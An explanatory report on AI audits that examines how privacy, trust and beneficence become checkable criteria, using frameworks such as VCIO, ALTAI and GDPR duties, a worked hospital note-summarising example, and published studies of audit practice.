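# Privacy, Trust and Beneficence in AI Audits

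## What is an AI audit, and where do privacy, trust and beneficence come in?

An AI audit is a structured examination that assesses an artificial intelligence system, or the organisation that makes or runs it, against stated criteria and reports the findings. The name and much of the procedure come from accounting, where auditors check a company's books against accounting rules so that investors do not have to rely on the company's word. In an AI audit, the evidence may be training data, source code, a model's answers to test questions or the minutes of a risk committee. The criteria may come from a law, a technical standard or a list of ethical principles.

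Privacy, trust and beneficence appear on many of those lists. Privacy concerns what happens to information about people. Trust is an attitude of relying on someone or something while at risk of being let down. Beneficence is the principle that one should promote the good of others. It goes further than non-maleficence, the principle that one should not cause harm. Auditors often check privacy, mention trust mostly as a reason for holding an audit, and seldom check beneficence.

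### The parts of an audit

*Who Audits the Auditors?* (Costanza-Chock et al., 2022) describes an AI auditor as someone who evaluates a system against specific criteria and gives findings and recommendations to the audited organisation, the public, or another body such as a regulator.

Suppose a hospital wants an audit of software that summarises doctors' notes. The object of the audit could be the software, the language model inside it, or the way the hospital buys and supervises such tools. A criterion is a statement specific enough for an auditor to find that it is met or not met, such as "the supplier deletes patient notes within 30 days". "The supplier respects privacy" is too vague. Without a criterion, the work may still be good research, but it cannot end in a pass or a failure. Evidence might include deletion logs, contracts, interviews with staff and tests of the software. The auditor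 has to be someone who did not build what is being audited, and writes a report for a particular readership explaining the findings and how they were reached.

Most audits involve two activities, which *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) calls verification and evaluation. Verification means confirming whether a specific claim is true, and evaluation means measuring or analysing the properties of a system or organisation. At the hospital, an auditor verifies the 30-day claim and evaluates how often the summaries leave out an allergy. Both activities are meant to give assurance to people who cannot look for themselves, meaning justified confidence that the claims are accurate or that the organisation meets the standard.

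### Who does the auditing

In a first-party audit, an organisation's internal team examines the organisation. In a second-party audit, the organisation hires a contractor to do so. In a third-party audit, an independent outsider does the work. Costanza-Chock and colleagues use "third-party" only for audits by outsiders who have no contract with the audit's target.

Internal teams usually have the best access to the system they audit but the least credibility. Amazon abandoned a potential hiring algorithm after an internal review found that it discriminated against women. The story made headlines in 2018, which is unusual because companies seldom disclose what their own auditors find. *Can AI be Auditable?* (Verma, Padh and Thelisson, 2025) gives that secrecy as one reason outsiders do not regard internal audits as independent. By contrast, ProPublica's journalists worked from outside and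 needed nobody's permission to analyse a score that the US justice system used to predict reoffending. They showed that it falsely flagged Black defendants as likely reoffenders at higher rates than white defendants.

Contractors fall awkwardly in between. The researchers Wilson and Mislove audited the candidate-screening company pymetrics under contract, reading its code and testing it on deliberately biased data. They published their methods and results in full, but pymetrics had funded the work and several of its employees were co-authors. The company also marketed the result as a "third-party audit", which many members of the research community objected to in an open letter. When the consultancy ORCAA audited another screening company, HireVue, critics faulted HireVue for misrepresenting the results and for requiring a non-disclosure agreement to read the final report. When a product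 is said to have been audited, it helps to know who paid for the audit and who may read the report.

Usage also varies. Brundage and colleagues call for third-party audits of the companies that build the most capable AI systems, and want the auditors to see model internals, governance records and other non-public material. Auditors need an agreement with the company to get that access, and the company usually pays for the audit, so under the stricter definition these would be second-party audits. Brundage and colleagues recognize the danger and propose safeguards, which probably matter more than what the audit is called: disclosure of financial ties, standard terms of engagement so that companies cannot shop for a friendly auditor, and cooling-off periods for people who move between auditing and industry.

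### Organisation, model or application

The object of an audit determines what the auditor can find. A governance audit examines the organisation, including who approves a new use of patient data, who can stop a release, and what happens after a complaint. A model audit examines the trained system on its own, for instance its error rates or whether it repeats passages from its training data. An application audit examines the model in use, together with a particular hospital's records, screens and staff. A model can pass every test and still be part of an application that shows one patient's summary to another patient's doctor.

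Brundage and colleagues call it an abstraction error to draw a conclusion about the whole from a part examined in isolation. They want auditors to examine the whole company, including systems it uses only internally. They accept that such audits do not replace assessment of how a system behaves in a particular high-risk setting, and that an audit of a downstream business is fully credible only if somebody has audited the model the business builds on.

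Methods for auditing AI systems as integrated wholes are new. *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link* (2026), a scoping review of this work, found more than 28 distinct approaches, from scorecards to simulations, and little agreement on terms. Healthcare made up 34.5% of the documents. General-purpose, generative and multi-modal systems together made up 29.3%, a small share given how many products now rely on them.

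Auditors can look for privacy problems in the organisation, the model and the application. A model benefits people only when it is used, so auditors have to study the application in use to find out whether patients do better with the note-summarising software. Doctors and patients may place their trust in the software, its supplier or the hospital, so an auditor cannot assess that trust by studying only the software.

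### Ethics-based auditing

An ethics-based audit takes its criteria from ethical principles, alone or alongside law and technical standards. *Ethics-based AI auditing* (Laine, Minkkinen and Mäntymäki, 2024) compares two definitions. Mökander and colleagues define it as a structured process of assessing an entity's past or present behaviour for "consistency with relevant principles or norms". *The algorithm audit* (Brown, Davidovic and Hasan, 2021) defines it as an assessment of an algorithm's "negative impact on the rights and interests of stakeholders" and of the situations or features that produce the impact. Laine and colleagues call the first definition deontological, because it focuses on duties and rules, and the second consequentialist, because it focuses on effects.

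What auditors examine depends on which definition they use. If the software's supplier has a published principle that patients should know when AI handles their notes, and follows it, the supplier passes an audit for consistency on that point. But the software might also drop more details from the notes of patients who speak through an interpreter. An audit for consistency can miss this if no principle on the supplier's list covers it, while an auditor who starts with the people affected should find it. The instrument that Brown and colleagues propose also starts with the people affected. It has a list of the interests that stakeholders may have, an assessment of metrics that describe the algorithm's ethically important features, and a matrix that shows which metric bears on which interest.

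Another weakness of consistency is that somebody has to choose the principles. Schiff, Kelley and Camacho Ibáñez (2024) point out in *The emergence of artificial intelligence ethics auditing* that audit criteria can include a firm's own AI principles. If those principles are modest, the firm will satisfy them easily.

Beneficence does not fit well under either definition. An audit for consistency can include it, but only if someone has listed it in a form specific enough to check. The definition by negative impact, as worded, leaves it out, because an algorithm that neither harms nor helps anyone would pass.

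### Where the list of principles comes from

Companies, governments and professional bodies wrote most of the early lists of AI ethics principles within a few years of one another. Jobin, Ienca and Vayena (2019) searched until April 2019 and collected 84 documents containing ethical principles or guidelines for AI, 88% of which had appeared after 2016. Private companies had issued 19 and government agencies 18. Twenty came from the United States and 14 from the United Kingdom, and no African or South American country had issued one of its own.

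Two reviewers independently coded the 84 documents and arrived at eleven principles, none of which appeared in every document. Transparency was the most common, appearing in 73. Privacy appeared in 47, beneficence in 41 and trust in 28.

These counts include even slight mentions. The codes for beneficence included "benefits", "well-being" and "common good", so a company's promise of benefits to its customers could count alongside a declaration about human flourishing. Jobin and colleagues report that the documents rarely define beneficence and often leave privacy undefined. Many of the documents call for more trust, but one warns against too much. The 84 documents therefore provide a shared vocabulary, but an auditor who uses one of these terms still has to decide what would count as meeting it.

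### What the research on auditing covers

Laine and colleagues examined how far academic work on AI auditing had adopted this vocabulary. They searched four databases for peer-reviewed articles and conference papers in English, published before March 2022, and retrieved 3,331 records. Screening by title, abstract and keywords left 343, and reading the full texts left 110. They found 30 more in the reference lists of those papers. They kept 93 of these 140 studies as ethics-based, meaning that each discussed at some length at least one of the principles or requirements in the guidelines of the European Commission's High-Level Expert Group on AI. They then coded the studies using the categories of Jobin and colleagues, to avoid selecting and analysing them by the same criteria.

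| Principle | Guidelines that mention it (Jobin and colleagues, of 84) | Audit studies that discuss it (Laine and colleagues, of 93) |
|---|---|---|
| Justice and fairness | 68 (81%) | 83 (89%) |
| Transparency | 73 (87%) | 54 (58%) |
| Non-maleficence | 60 (71%) | 41 (44%) |
| Responsibility | 60 (71%) | 39 (42%) |
| Privacy | 47 (56%) | 25 (27%) |
| Trust | 28 (33%) | 22 (24%) |
| Beneficence | 41 (49%) | 20 (22%) |
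| Freedom and autonomy | 34 (40%) | 13 (14%) |

Fairness is the only principle with a larger share among the audit studies than among the guidelines. The shares of privacy and beneficence fall by more than half. Some of that fall is due to method, because Laine and colleagues counted a term only where a study connected it with auditing, and the earlier review had no such condition. But this rule can't explain the gap between 83 studies and 20, because it applied to both counts.

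Laine and colleagues' table and text differ by one study in their counts for fairness (83 and 84), transparency, non-maleficence and responsibility, which is too small a difference to matter. Their count of 22 studies for trust is less certain. Jobin and colleagues coded trust by the word "trust" alone, but Laine and colleagues' table also lists under trust all the terms for freedom and autonomy, such as "consent", "choice" and "self-determination". If they coded that way, the 22 studies include all 13 on freedom and autonomy, and as few as nine might discuss trust itself. A copying error in the table seems more likely, because their discussion of the trust studies covers only trust and trustworthiness. It is safest to say that between nine and 22 of the 93 studies discussed trust.

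Beneficence fares worst in substance too: Laine and colleagues characterise it as a general goal of auditing and not something that auditors check directly.

### What auditors do in practice

Paid audits differ from the audits described in papers. Between April and August 2022, Schiff and colleagues interviewed 34 people who conducted, coordinated or facilitated reviews of AI ethics or governance. They worked for 23 organisations in seven countries. Eighteen organisations audited others, and five had in-house auditors. Of the 23, ten did governance audits, five audited particular algorithms, four did both, and four sold auditing software.

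The work followed the planning, performing and reporting stages of a financial audit. The auditors focused narrowly on bias, privacy and explainability (whether people can understand why a system gave a certain output), which Schiff and colleagues attribute to regulation that treats AI mainly as a technical risk to manage. Regulation, especially the EU AI Act, then still a proposal, was also the most common reason for commissioning an audit, followed by reputation. So privacy was a standard part of commercial audits, though barely a quarter of the academic studies discussed it. Laws protected it, and software vendors sold assessments of it. Clients also hoped that audits would help them gain the trust of customers and employees.

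Many interviewees had no specific metric for the success of an audit, and some were intrigued by the question because they had never considered it. Others named a drop in a bias measure, a finished report, or a client that acted on the recommendations. Almost all reports went to readers inside the client organisation. The auditors talked mostly to technical staff and risk managers, and sought out members of the public in only a few cases. That may be tolerable in an audit of explainability, but an auditor can hardly judge whether a system has earned people's trust or benefited them without consulting those people.

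Several interviewees doubted that their work was auditing rather than consulting. One said that clients were "nowhere near ready to perform audits" because they lacked the governance that an audit would examine. The sample is limited. Schiff and colleagues approached 100 people, used only English and Spanish with them, and found nearly all their material in the private sector, so the sample leaves out journalists and campaign groups, who do publish.

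### Changes since 2022

The EU AI Act came into effect in August 2024, and auditing has spread. In *AI Use Has Reached 90% in Internal Audit. Is Assurance Keeping Up?*, an article in the accounting trade press, Loupe (2026) reports that 77% of internal audit functions have AI assessments in their plans. The figure covers only planned assessments and doesn't show what they will examine.

Newer evidence on reporting mostly supports the findings of the 2022 interviews. The ten experts interviewed for *Audit Cards* (2025) said that many evaluation reports lack detail on how the evaluators were chosen and trained, and that people judge evaluators informally, by impression and reputation. Auditors read the reports more than policymakers do. Brundage and colleagues describe a similar situation at the leading AI companies in January 2026. Most outside assessments rely on public information and publicly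 accessible products. When a company gives assessors more access, it does so under a one-off contract whose terms the public rarely sees, and it can substantially influence the timing, the scope and the publication of the results.

*Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026), the Center for Democracy and Technology's survey of American bills and industry plans, calls it "notoriously difficult" to build evaluations that reliably measure what assessors want them to.

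The topics that audits cover have changed more than they have expanded. The audits that Brundage and colleagues propose would cover misuse, unintended behaviour, information security and social effects such as addiction to AI. They would treat privacy mainly as a security matter, through the theft of user data. The audits are meant to create trust, and should give even sceptics of the companies justified confidence. All four categories concern risk, so a company could satisfy such an auditor without anyone asking whether its systems leave people better off.

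## How does a principle become a criterion that an auditor can check?

Before an auditor can check whether a system respects a principle such as privacy, someone has to narrow the principle, step by step, to a criterion that can be tested against evidence. Each step involves a choice, and different choices can lead to opposite verdicts on the same system.

### From principle to verdict

Take the hospital software that summarises doctors' notes. A complete chain for one aspect of privacy might look like this:

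| Step | Example |
|---|---|
| Principle | Respect patients' privacy |
| Definition | Only the staff who care for a patient see that patient's notes |
| Criterion | The software does not put one patient's details into another patient's summary |
| Indicator | The share of test requests that return another patient's details |
| Evidence | 2,000 test requests, of which 4 returned such details |
| Threshold | None |
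| Verdict | Not met |

The definition limits what testing can show. This definition covers who sees the notes inside the hospital, so even a perfect result would not establish whether the supplier may use them to train its next model.

The threshold matters just as much. A hospital that tolerated errors in up to 0.5% of requests would pass the same software on the same evidence, because 4 in 2,000 is 0.2%. Even if none of the 2,000 requests had failed, the test would not prove that the software never mixes up patients. If the requests were independent, the auditor could be 95% confident only that the true error rate was below about 0.15%. A hospital that produces 10,000 summaries a month could still have up to about 15 errors a month at that rate.

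In *The Eticas AI Risk Taxonomy*, Galdon Clavell, Accuosto and Gohar (2026), who work for the audit firm Eticas, give a complete, real example of linking a risk to an indicator and evidence. They object that at least 74 classifications of AI risk exist and almost all stop at naming the risks. Their example is the risk that a model reveals personal data. The indicator is the share of trials in which the model's output contains personal data that someone entered into the conversation. For evidence, they used published benchmark results on email addresses from GPT-4-0314, an early version of GPT-4. The model disclosed the addresses in 0% of trials when simply asked, in 51% when the prompt included one example of such a disclosure, and in 84% when it included three.

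Eticas converts each rate into a severity from 0 to 5. The three severities were 1, 4 and 5, and the worst one set the grade at E, the lowest available.

The severity bands depend on how the data got out. The most severe band starts at a disclosure rate of 60% for data that a user entered, but at 30% for data that the model memorised in training, because the people concerned don't know they are exposed. The distinction seems sensible, but the thresholds aren't derived from data, and Galdon Clavell and colleagues call the bands a first-pass calibration. They disclose the thresholds for this example and keep the rest for the firm's own use, so outsiders can't check most of the judgements behind an Eticas grade.

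### The VCIO model

The AI Ethics Impact Group's *From Principles to Practice* (2020) introduced the VCIO (values, criteria, indicators and observables) model. VDE, a German association for electrical engineering and information technology, later turned the model into a specification, VDE SPEC 90012. Hauschke and Hildebrandt wrote the specification, *VCIO based description of systems for AI trustworthiness characterisation* (2022), with a project group from universities and companies including BASF, Siemens and SAP. Bosch was one of the project's two initiators. Companies that might want their products to get good grades therefore helped set the grading requirements.

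The grades run from A to G, an idea VDE (2022) took from the energy labels on household appliances. Unlike an energy label, which reports one physical quantity, a VCIO grade combines answers to questions about documents, procedures and software.

In the model, a value is a broad concern such as privacy. Criteria define what would fulfil or violate it. Indicators are questions that help an assessor find out whether a criterion is met, and observables are the possible answers, each with a grade. Privacy has three criteria and eight indicators. The best and worst answers are roughly these:

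| Criterion | Indicator | Grade A | Grade G |
|---|---|---|---|
| P1: data processing | P1.1: compliance with the GDPR, the EU's data protection law | Yes | No |
| P2: protection of personal data | P2.1: anonymity of the data used | A reasoned case that the dataset contains no personal data | No measures |
| | P2.2: extraction of personal data from the system | Assurance that nobody can extract any, justified in a report | No measures |
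| | P2.3: attacks on the live system | Analysis of attacks and risks, countermeasures, strict access control and penetration tests | No measures |
| P3: consent, information and influence | P3.1: privacy impact assessment shown during consent | Yes, adapted to different user groups | No |
| | P3.2: the same assessment open to affected people who are not users | Yes, adapted to different groups | No |
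| | P3.3: affected people can review and correct their data | Easily, with notices and contact details | No |
| | P3.4: design of the consent process | Checked for manipulation, with precautions and opt-in for everyone affected | No check |

For P2.2 at the hospital, the value is privacy, the criterion is the protection of personal data, and the indicator is whether anyone can extract such data from the system. The assessor then has to choose the observable that fits. The specification gives two example attacks, including membership inference, which is an attempt to find out whether a particular record was in the training data, but it gives no success rate at which the grade changes. An answer below grade A covers systems from which personal data can be extracted only with "high effort", and two competent assessors could easily disagree about what counts as high.

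An even lower answer, though still above G, covers systems from which personal data can "easily be extracted", provided that a public report explains the risk. A supplier therefore gets a better privacy grade for admitting a leak than for doing nothing. The admission somewhat helps patients who can still refuse to have their notes processed, but it does little for those whose records are already in the training data.

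P1.1 has the opposite problem. It reduces an entire law to one yes-or-no question, and an assessor needs a separate audit to answer it properly.

Hauschke and Hildebrandt set no minimum grade. The specification describes a product, and the buyer or regulator decides what is good enough, so the last two steps of the chain happen outside the specification. For example, a hospital might require a B for privacy, while a games company might accept a D.

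Martin, Schmidt and Hillerbrand (2025) rework the model by adding a layer of principles between values and criteria, because they regard a value as a desirable state and a principle as a guide to action. On that view, well-being is a value, and the duty to promote it is a principle. They tried their version on a robot that searches for radiological hazards and on software that swaps faces in images. They argue that the indicators have to change with the context. This is hard to reconcile with the energy label, which lets buyers compare two fridges because the same test applies to both. If indicators were adapted to each product, buyers would lose that comparison.

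### How the main frameworks treat the three principles

Several other frameworks cover some or all of the same topics. *The Assessment List for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence (ALTAI)* (2020), by the High-Level Expert Group on AI, turns the seven requirements of the group's earlier ethics guidelines into a voluntary questionnaire that organisations fill in about their own systems. Singapore's AI Verify combines software tests with checks of an organisation's procedures under eleven principles, and its makers extended it to generative AI in 2025. The standards arm of IEEE, an engineers' association, runs a certification programme called CertifAIEd. The AI Risk Management Framework, from the US standards institute NIST, is voluntary.

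The remaining three are international standards. ISO/IEC 42001 sets requirements for an organisation's AI management system, meaning its policies, responsibilities and procedures. Organisations can obtain certification against it. ISO/IEC 42005 gives guidance on assessing how an AI system affects individuals and society. ISO/IEC 42006 sets requirements for the bodies that audit and certify organisations against 42001.

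| Framework | Privacy | Trust | Beneficence |
|---|---|---|---|
| VDE SPEC 90012, version 1.0 (2022) | One of five graded values | Overall aim | Not at all |
| ALTAI (2020) | One of seven requirements, together with data governance | Overall aim, with a question on over-reliance | Under another name: societal and environmental well-being |
| AI Verify (2022, extended 2025) | Under another name: data governance | Overall aim | Under another name: inclusive growth, societal and environmental well-being |
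| IEEE CertifAIEd | One of four sets of criteria | Overall aim | Not at all |
| NIST AI Risk Management Framework 1.0 (2023) | One of seven characteristics of trustworthy AI | Overall aim | Not a characteristic, but organisations should document potential benefits |
| ISO/IEC 42001 (2023) | An objective that the organisation may adopt | Overall aim | Only through a required assessment of effects on people and society |
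| ISO/IEC 42005 (2025) | One of the effects to consider | Overall aim | Under another name: benefits, recorded alongside harms |
| ISO/IEC 42006 (2025) | Not a criterion for AI systems | Overall aim: confidence in certificates | Not at all |

Privacy is the only one of the three principles that most of these frameworks assess under its own name. Trust is the reason for assessing everything else. ALTAI comes closest to testing trust directly, with a question on whether the organisation has procedures to stop users from relying on the system too much.

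Papademas, Ziouvelou and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Ethical Principles and Algorithmic Methods*, match beneficence with ALTAI's requirement of societal and environmental well-being. The introduction to that requirement supports the match, since it includes the sentence "AI should be used to benefit all human beings". But the questions under the requirement are much narrower, covering possible negative impacts on the environment, democracy and society at large, and the risk that workers lose skills. A harmless but useless system could do well on nearly all of them. Under transparency, the High-Level Expert Group does ask whether the developer communicated the system's benefits to users, but this assumes that the system has some.

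The NIST framework comes closer to a criterion that an auditor can check, because organisations that follow it examine and document a system's potential benefits. But a potential benefit is a forecast, and a company can document one before anybody has used the product.

The available tools also cover some principles and stages of development better than others. *A Critical Analysis of Trustworthy AI Tools* (Papademas, Ziouvelou and colleagues, 2026) analysed a catalogue that held 938 tools and 24 trust or quality marks in July 2025. The catalogue is kept by the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries. The tools concentrated on transparency, fairness and robustness. Privacy was well represented among procedural tools such as checklists and template policies, which suit consent and data management. The trust marks mostly covered testing and operation, with much less coverage of design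 and data collection, the stages where developers make many of the decisions that affect privacy.

Automated measurements are even rarer in the ethics literature. Palumbo, Carneiro and Alves (2024), in *Objective metrics for ethical AI*, searched for papers from January 2018 to June 2023 and found 12 that offered at least one metric they considered objective. All 12 dealt with fairness, with 15 metrics between them, and none had a metric for privacy or well-being. The result for privacy is misleading, because the search required the word "ethics", which computer scientists who measure data leakage seldom use. Palumbo and colleagues also excluded anything that needs human judgement, which rules out most ways of studying well-being. Even so, this literature had no ready-made way to measure beneficence automatically.

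### Process and outcome criteria

A process criterion concerns what an organisation did, such as "the supplier completed a privacy impact assessment before any patient's notes entered the software". An outcome criterion concerns what happened to people, such as "no patient's details reached anyone outside the care team last year" or "patients left hospital with fewer errors in their medication lists than they would have without the software". Technical tests, such as the 2,000 test requests, fall between the two because they show how the software behaves, which is evidence of what might happen to patients but not a record of what did.

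ALTAI consists largely of process questions that begin with "did you". The first privacy question is whether the organisation considered the system's impact on the right to privacy. A supplier could truthfully answer yes even if it found the impact to be severe and released the product anyway.

Process criteria are popular because the organisation controls the process and keeps the records. An impact assessment, for example, has a date and a signature, an auditor can read it in an afternoon, and two auditors will usually agree on whether it exists. Outcomes are harder to check because they take months to appear, and Schiff and colleagues found that auditors seldom consult the people affected.

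To check a benefit, the auditor also needs a baseline, an estimate of what would have happened without the system. If medication errors fell by a tenth after the hospital bought the software, the cause might be the software or the two pharmacists the hospital hired that spring.

A further difficulty with privacy outcomes is that people often do not find out that someone has seen their data. A supplier that never looks for leaks will have few on record, so an auditor who counted only known incidents could rate a careless supplier above a careful one. An outcome criterion for privacy therefore needs a process criterion beside it for whether anyone looked for leaks.

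Process criteria can also identify wrongs that lead to no bad outcome. Martin and colleagues describe a job applicant whom software rejects because of gender after the applicant has already lost interest in the job. The rejection is wrong even though it changes nothing for the applicant. The same is often true of privacy. If the hospital gives notes to a supplier without permission, it wrongs the patients even if nobody misuses the notes. An auditor can also apply process criteria earlier, while the supplier can still fix the fault.

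That defence is much weaker for beneficence. Getting permission and giving notice are part of respecting privacy, so an auditor who checks for them is checking directly whether privacy is respected. But having a plan to help patients doesn't mean that they are helped. If a beneficence audit used only process criteria, a system could get full marks without ever having improved anyone's life.

### Adding up the scores

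Most audits have to combine several indicators. Suppose an auditor scores two systems on four privacy indicators, from 0 for complete failure to 3 for full marks: the impact assessment, the deletion of old records, staff access and resistance to data extraction. System A scores 3, 3, 3 and 0. System B scores 2, 2, 2 and 3. Both total 9, for an average of 2.25.

System A, though, has excellent paperwork and gives up patients' records to anyone who knows how to ask. The average conceals this, and the choice of rule decides which system passes:

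| Rule | System A (3, 3, 3, 0) | System B (2, 2, 2, 3) | Who passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of at least 2 | 2.25 | 2.25 | Both |
| Average of at least 2, and no indicator at 0 | 2.25, with a 0 | 2.25 | Only B |
| Average of at least 2, with extraction counted twice | 1.8 | 2.4 | Only B |
| Full marks on at least three indicators | Three | One | Only A |

Averaging scores assumes that a high score makes up for a low one. That is reasonable when the scores measure two ways of achieving the same thing, but not when they measure independent safeguards, since prompt deletion of old records does not protect the ones that remain. Averaging also assumes that the step from 0 to 1 is worth as much as the step from 2 to 3, although going from no access control to some probably matters more than going from good to excellent.

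The VCIO specification mostly uses averages. Grades A to G count as 0 to 6, so lower numbers are better. The assessor averages the indicators within each criterion and rounds to a whole number, then does the same with the criteria. Two kinds of indicator can override the average. A G on a "negative anchor" makes its whole criterion a G, and an A on a "positive anchor" makes its whole criterion an A.

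P2.1, on the anonymity of the data, is a positive anchor. Suppose the supplier trained the software on invented notes and took no measures against extraction or attacks. The three indicators under P2 would get A, G and G. These grades score 0, 6 and 6, which average 4, or an E, but the anchor raises the result to an A. That is fair if the system holds no personal data at all, but the hospital's software handles real notes every day. An assessor who applied P2.1 only to the training data would therefore give an A for data protection to a live system with no defences.

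The next level has no anchors, and the scores for the three criteria are averaged. A product that does not comply with the GDPR gets a G for P1. If it gets an A for both P2 and P3, its scores of 6, 0 and 0 average 2, which is a C for privacy. Making GDPR compliance a negative anchor would not help, because P1 has no other indicators and is already at G. The specification would need a rule that caps the grade for the whole value when one criterion fails.

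Galdon Clavell and colleagues avoid this by grading on the worst result. Their three disclosure rates average 45%, well below the 60% at which the most severe band starts, and that average would hide the most useful finding, that the model's refusals collapsed after a single example. They also label the failure as isolated or widespread, since the worst result alone doesn't show this.

A no-zeros rule, which fails any system that scores zero on any indicator, can reject sound systems. Suppose each indicator has a 5% chance of wrongly showing a complete failure because of a faulty test or a missing document. With four independent indicators, a sound system would fail about 19% of the time. With 20, it would fail about 64% of the time. The rule therefore works best for a short list of safeguards that nobody would give up for higher scores elsewhere, and when auditors recheck any zero before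 reaching a verdict. Whatever rule they use, auditors should publish the separate scores next to the total so that readers who disagree with the weighting can recalculate it.

### Do the scores capture the principle?

A precise score can still measure the wrong thing. Construct validity is the degree to which a measurement captures the concept it is said to measure. Jacobs and Wallach brought the idea from the social sciences to the study of algorithms in *Measurement and Fairness* (2021). Researchers cannot directly observe concepts such as fairness or the risk of reoffending, so they infer them from things they can observe, using assumptions. Arrest records, for example, are a poor measure of crime if the police watch some neighbourhoods more closely than others.

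Wallach and colleagues developed the argument for generative AI in *Evaluating Generative AI Systems Is a Social Science Measurement Challenge* (2025). They distinguish between the broad concept with its competing meanings, an explicit definition of it, the instrument that measures it, and the resulting measurements. They criticize evaluators' tendency to go straight from the broad concept to the instrument. Without an explicit definition, people cannot tell whether they disagree about what privacy is or about how to test for it.

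The VCIO grade for fairness, for example, combines three equally weighted criteria: fairness during development, working conditions in the supply chain, and ecological sustainability, which includes whether the data centres run on renewable energy. By the arithmetic above, a system with a G for the first and an A for the other two gets a C for fairness. All three are worthy aims, but a buyer who sees that C is unlikely to guess that the developer may have done nothing about discrimination and offset this with high grades for working conditions and sustainability.

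Validity also requires some consistency, since a score that depends on who fills in the form partly measures that person. *Assessment of Trustworthiness of an Industrial AI System using ALTAI* (Tokas, Omerovic and Halvorsrud, 2026) tested this on a product recommender for a Norwegian marketplace for used goods. Three researchers and the company each completed ALTAI separately. Although the researchers had first reviewed the framework together and compared notes on a trial section, the transparency scores ranged from zero, given by one researcher, to about 4, given by the company. The company also gave itself about 4 for privacy, which the same researcher rated only moderate.

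The company rated itself low on most other requirements, so self-flattery does not explain the whole pattern. Tokas and colleagues attribute the spread partly to differences in expertise, interpretation and access to documents. Even the company's managers could not answer some of the questions, because they had bought the recommender from a supplier. Four assessments of one product are a small sample, but they show that an ALTAI score from a single assessor should not decide a purchase. Tokas and colleagues recommend using the questionnaire to structure discussion and warn against treating its scores as objective measurements.

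The usual reply is that validity is a matter of degree and that an imperfect measure is better than none. A hospital, for example, must choose some software, and it will choose better with test results than without them. This argument is fair as long as the auditor reports what the measure leaves out, but it doesn't justify reducing the results to a single letter grade.

Publishing a measure can also make it worse. Goodhart's law is best known in the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern's wording: when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure. A supplier that needs a better grade for P3.1 can add a screen about privacy impacts to its consent process, and patients will click past it. A developer can train a model to withhold email addresses in exactly the situations a public benchmark covers, while the model still reveals phone numbers.

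Auditors can make tests harder to game by varying them, keeping some secret until the day of the audit, and scoring each type of personal data separately, as Galdon Clavell and colleagues do. Secrecy also makes a test harder for outsiders to criticise, so a reasonable compromise is to publish the definitions, thresholds and rules for combining scores, and withhold only the specific test questions.

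### Are principles the wrong place to start?

Some critics think better measurement will not be enough to turn principles into criteria an auditor can check. In *Principles Alone Cannot Guarantee Ethical AI* (2019), Mittelstadt compares AI with medicine, which supplied the model for many lists of AI principles. Doctors share the aim of promoting their patients' health, and have a long professional history, tested ways of turning principles into practice, and legal and professional bodies that hold them to account. AI developers had none of these to the same degree. Agreement on words like "fairness" could therefore hide deep disagreement about what they require.

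In *The uselessness of AI ethics* (2022), Munn calls AI ethics principles meaningless because people dispute what they mean, isolated because the industry and its training largely ignore ethics, and toothless because breaking them has no consequences. Munn also argues that they take money and attention away from work that might do more good.

The AI Ethics Impact Group, which designed VCIO, concedes part of this. It accepts that nobody can deduce criteria from values, or indicators from criteria, and that people have to make new value judgements at every level. But it argues that the model makes those judgements visible. A critic can object that P2.2 should not give a leaking system credit for a public report, which is a more useful argument than one about whether privacy matters.

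The objections also don't apply equally to all three principles. Data protection law sets an agreed minimum for privacy and penalties for falling below it, so privacy is no longer "toothless". Beneficence has no comparable law, so the criticism still applies to it. Munn objects to lists of principles that never become criteria, and names closer attention to accuracy and auditing as one of the alternatives to ethical principles.

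In *A Capability Approach to AI Ethics*, Ratti and Graves (2025) would replace the principles at the top of the chain with the capability approach. The economist Amartya Sen and the philosopher Martha Nussbaum developed this approach, which judges policies by what people are able to do and be, not only by what they achieve. For example, someone who fasts and someone who starves both go without food, but only the first has a choice. Ratti and Graves argue that AI tools matter ethically because they widen or narrow such choices, and that lists of principles leave this vague.

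They anticipate the objection that if auditors struggle to tell whether a system violates autonomy or justice, capabilities look no easier to check and involve more theory. They answer by pointing to conversion factors, the capabilities approach's term for the personal, social or environmental conditions that let a person turn a resource into a real opportunity. For example, a bicycle is much more useful to someone in the Netherlands, which has cycle paths, than to someone in a desert.

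Suppose the hospital's software also produces plain-language summaries for patients. Their usefulness depends on whether the patient reads the language, has a device to open them on, and can reach a nurse with a question. An auditor can check each of these conditions, but testing the summaries alone would miss all three.

This helps auditors assess beneficence because it directs them to the people who are supposed to benefit. But someone still has to decide which capabilities count and how much of each is enough, and Ratti and Graves note that Nussbaum's minimum level is unclear. If 70% of patients can open and understand their summaries, the auditor still needs a threshold to decide whether the hospital has passed.

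## What do data protection audits of AI examine?

Privacy is easier to audit than trust or beneficence because legislators have already turned much of it into specific duties. The VCIO specification contains a single question about the GDPR, whereas a data protection auditor looks for evidence that the organisation fulfils each duty.

The UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), has audited providers of AI recruitment tools and police forces that use facial recognition. Its published findings show how much such audits can uncover and why a good result does not guarantee people's privacy.

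### Data protection principles as criteria

The UK kept its own version of the GDPR after leaving the EU, so the main criteria are similar in both places. They apply to personal data, meaning any information about an identifiable person.

The principle of accountability makes these criteria unusually practical for auditors, because an organisation must both comply with the law and be able to show that it does. If the supplier of the hospital's note-summarising software cannot explain why it keeps patients' notes for six years, that is already a failure, and the auditor does not need to prove that anyone was harmed.

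Who has to provide the evidence depends on who is the controller and who is the processor. A controller decides why and how to use personal data, and a processor handles the data on the controller's instructions. When the hospital has the supplier summarise notes, the hospital is the controller and the supplier is its processor. If the supplier also uses the notes to improve a product it sells to other hospitals, it becomes a controller for that use and takes on most of the duties.

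| Criterion | What the organisation must do | Evidence an auditor asks for |
|---|---|---|
| Lawful basis | Have a legal ground for each use of personal data, and meet a further condition for "special category" data such as health or ethnicity | A record of every use and its legal ground, consent logs, and any written assessment weighing the organisation's interests against people's rights |
| Purpose limitation | Avoid reusing data for a purpose incompatible with the original one | Maps of where data flows, contracts with data vendors, and the reasoning behind any reuse for training |
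| Data minimisation | Use only the data that the purpose requires | A list of data fields with a reason for each |
| Transparency | Tell people what it does with their data and why, normally within a month if it got the data from someone else | Privacy notices, proof that people received them, and a plain explanation of how the AI produces its outputs |
| Security | Protect data in proportion to the risk | Access permissions and logs, results of security tests, and a plan for handling breaches |
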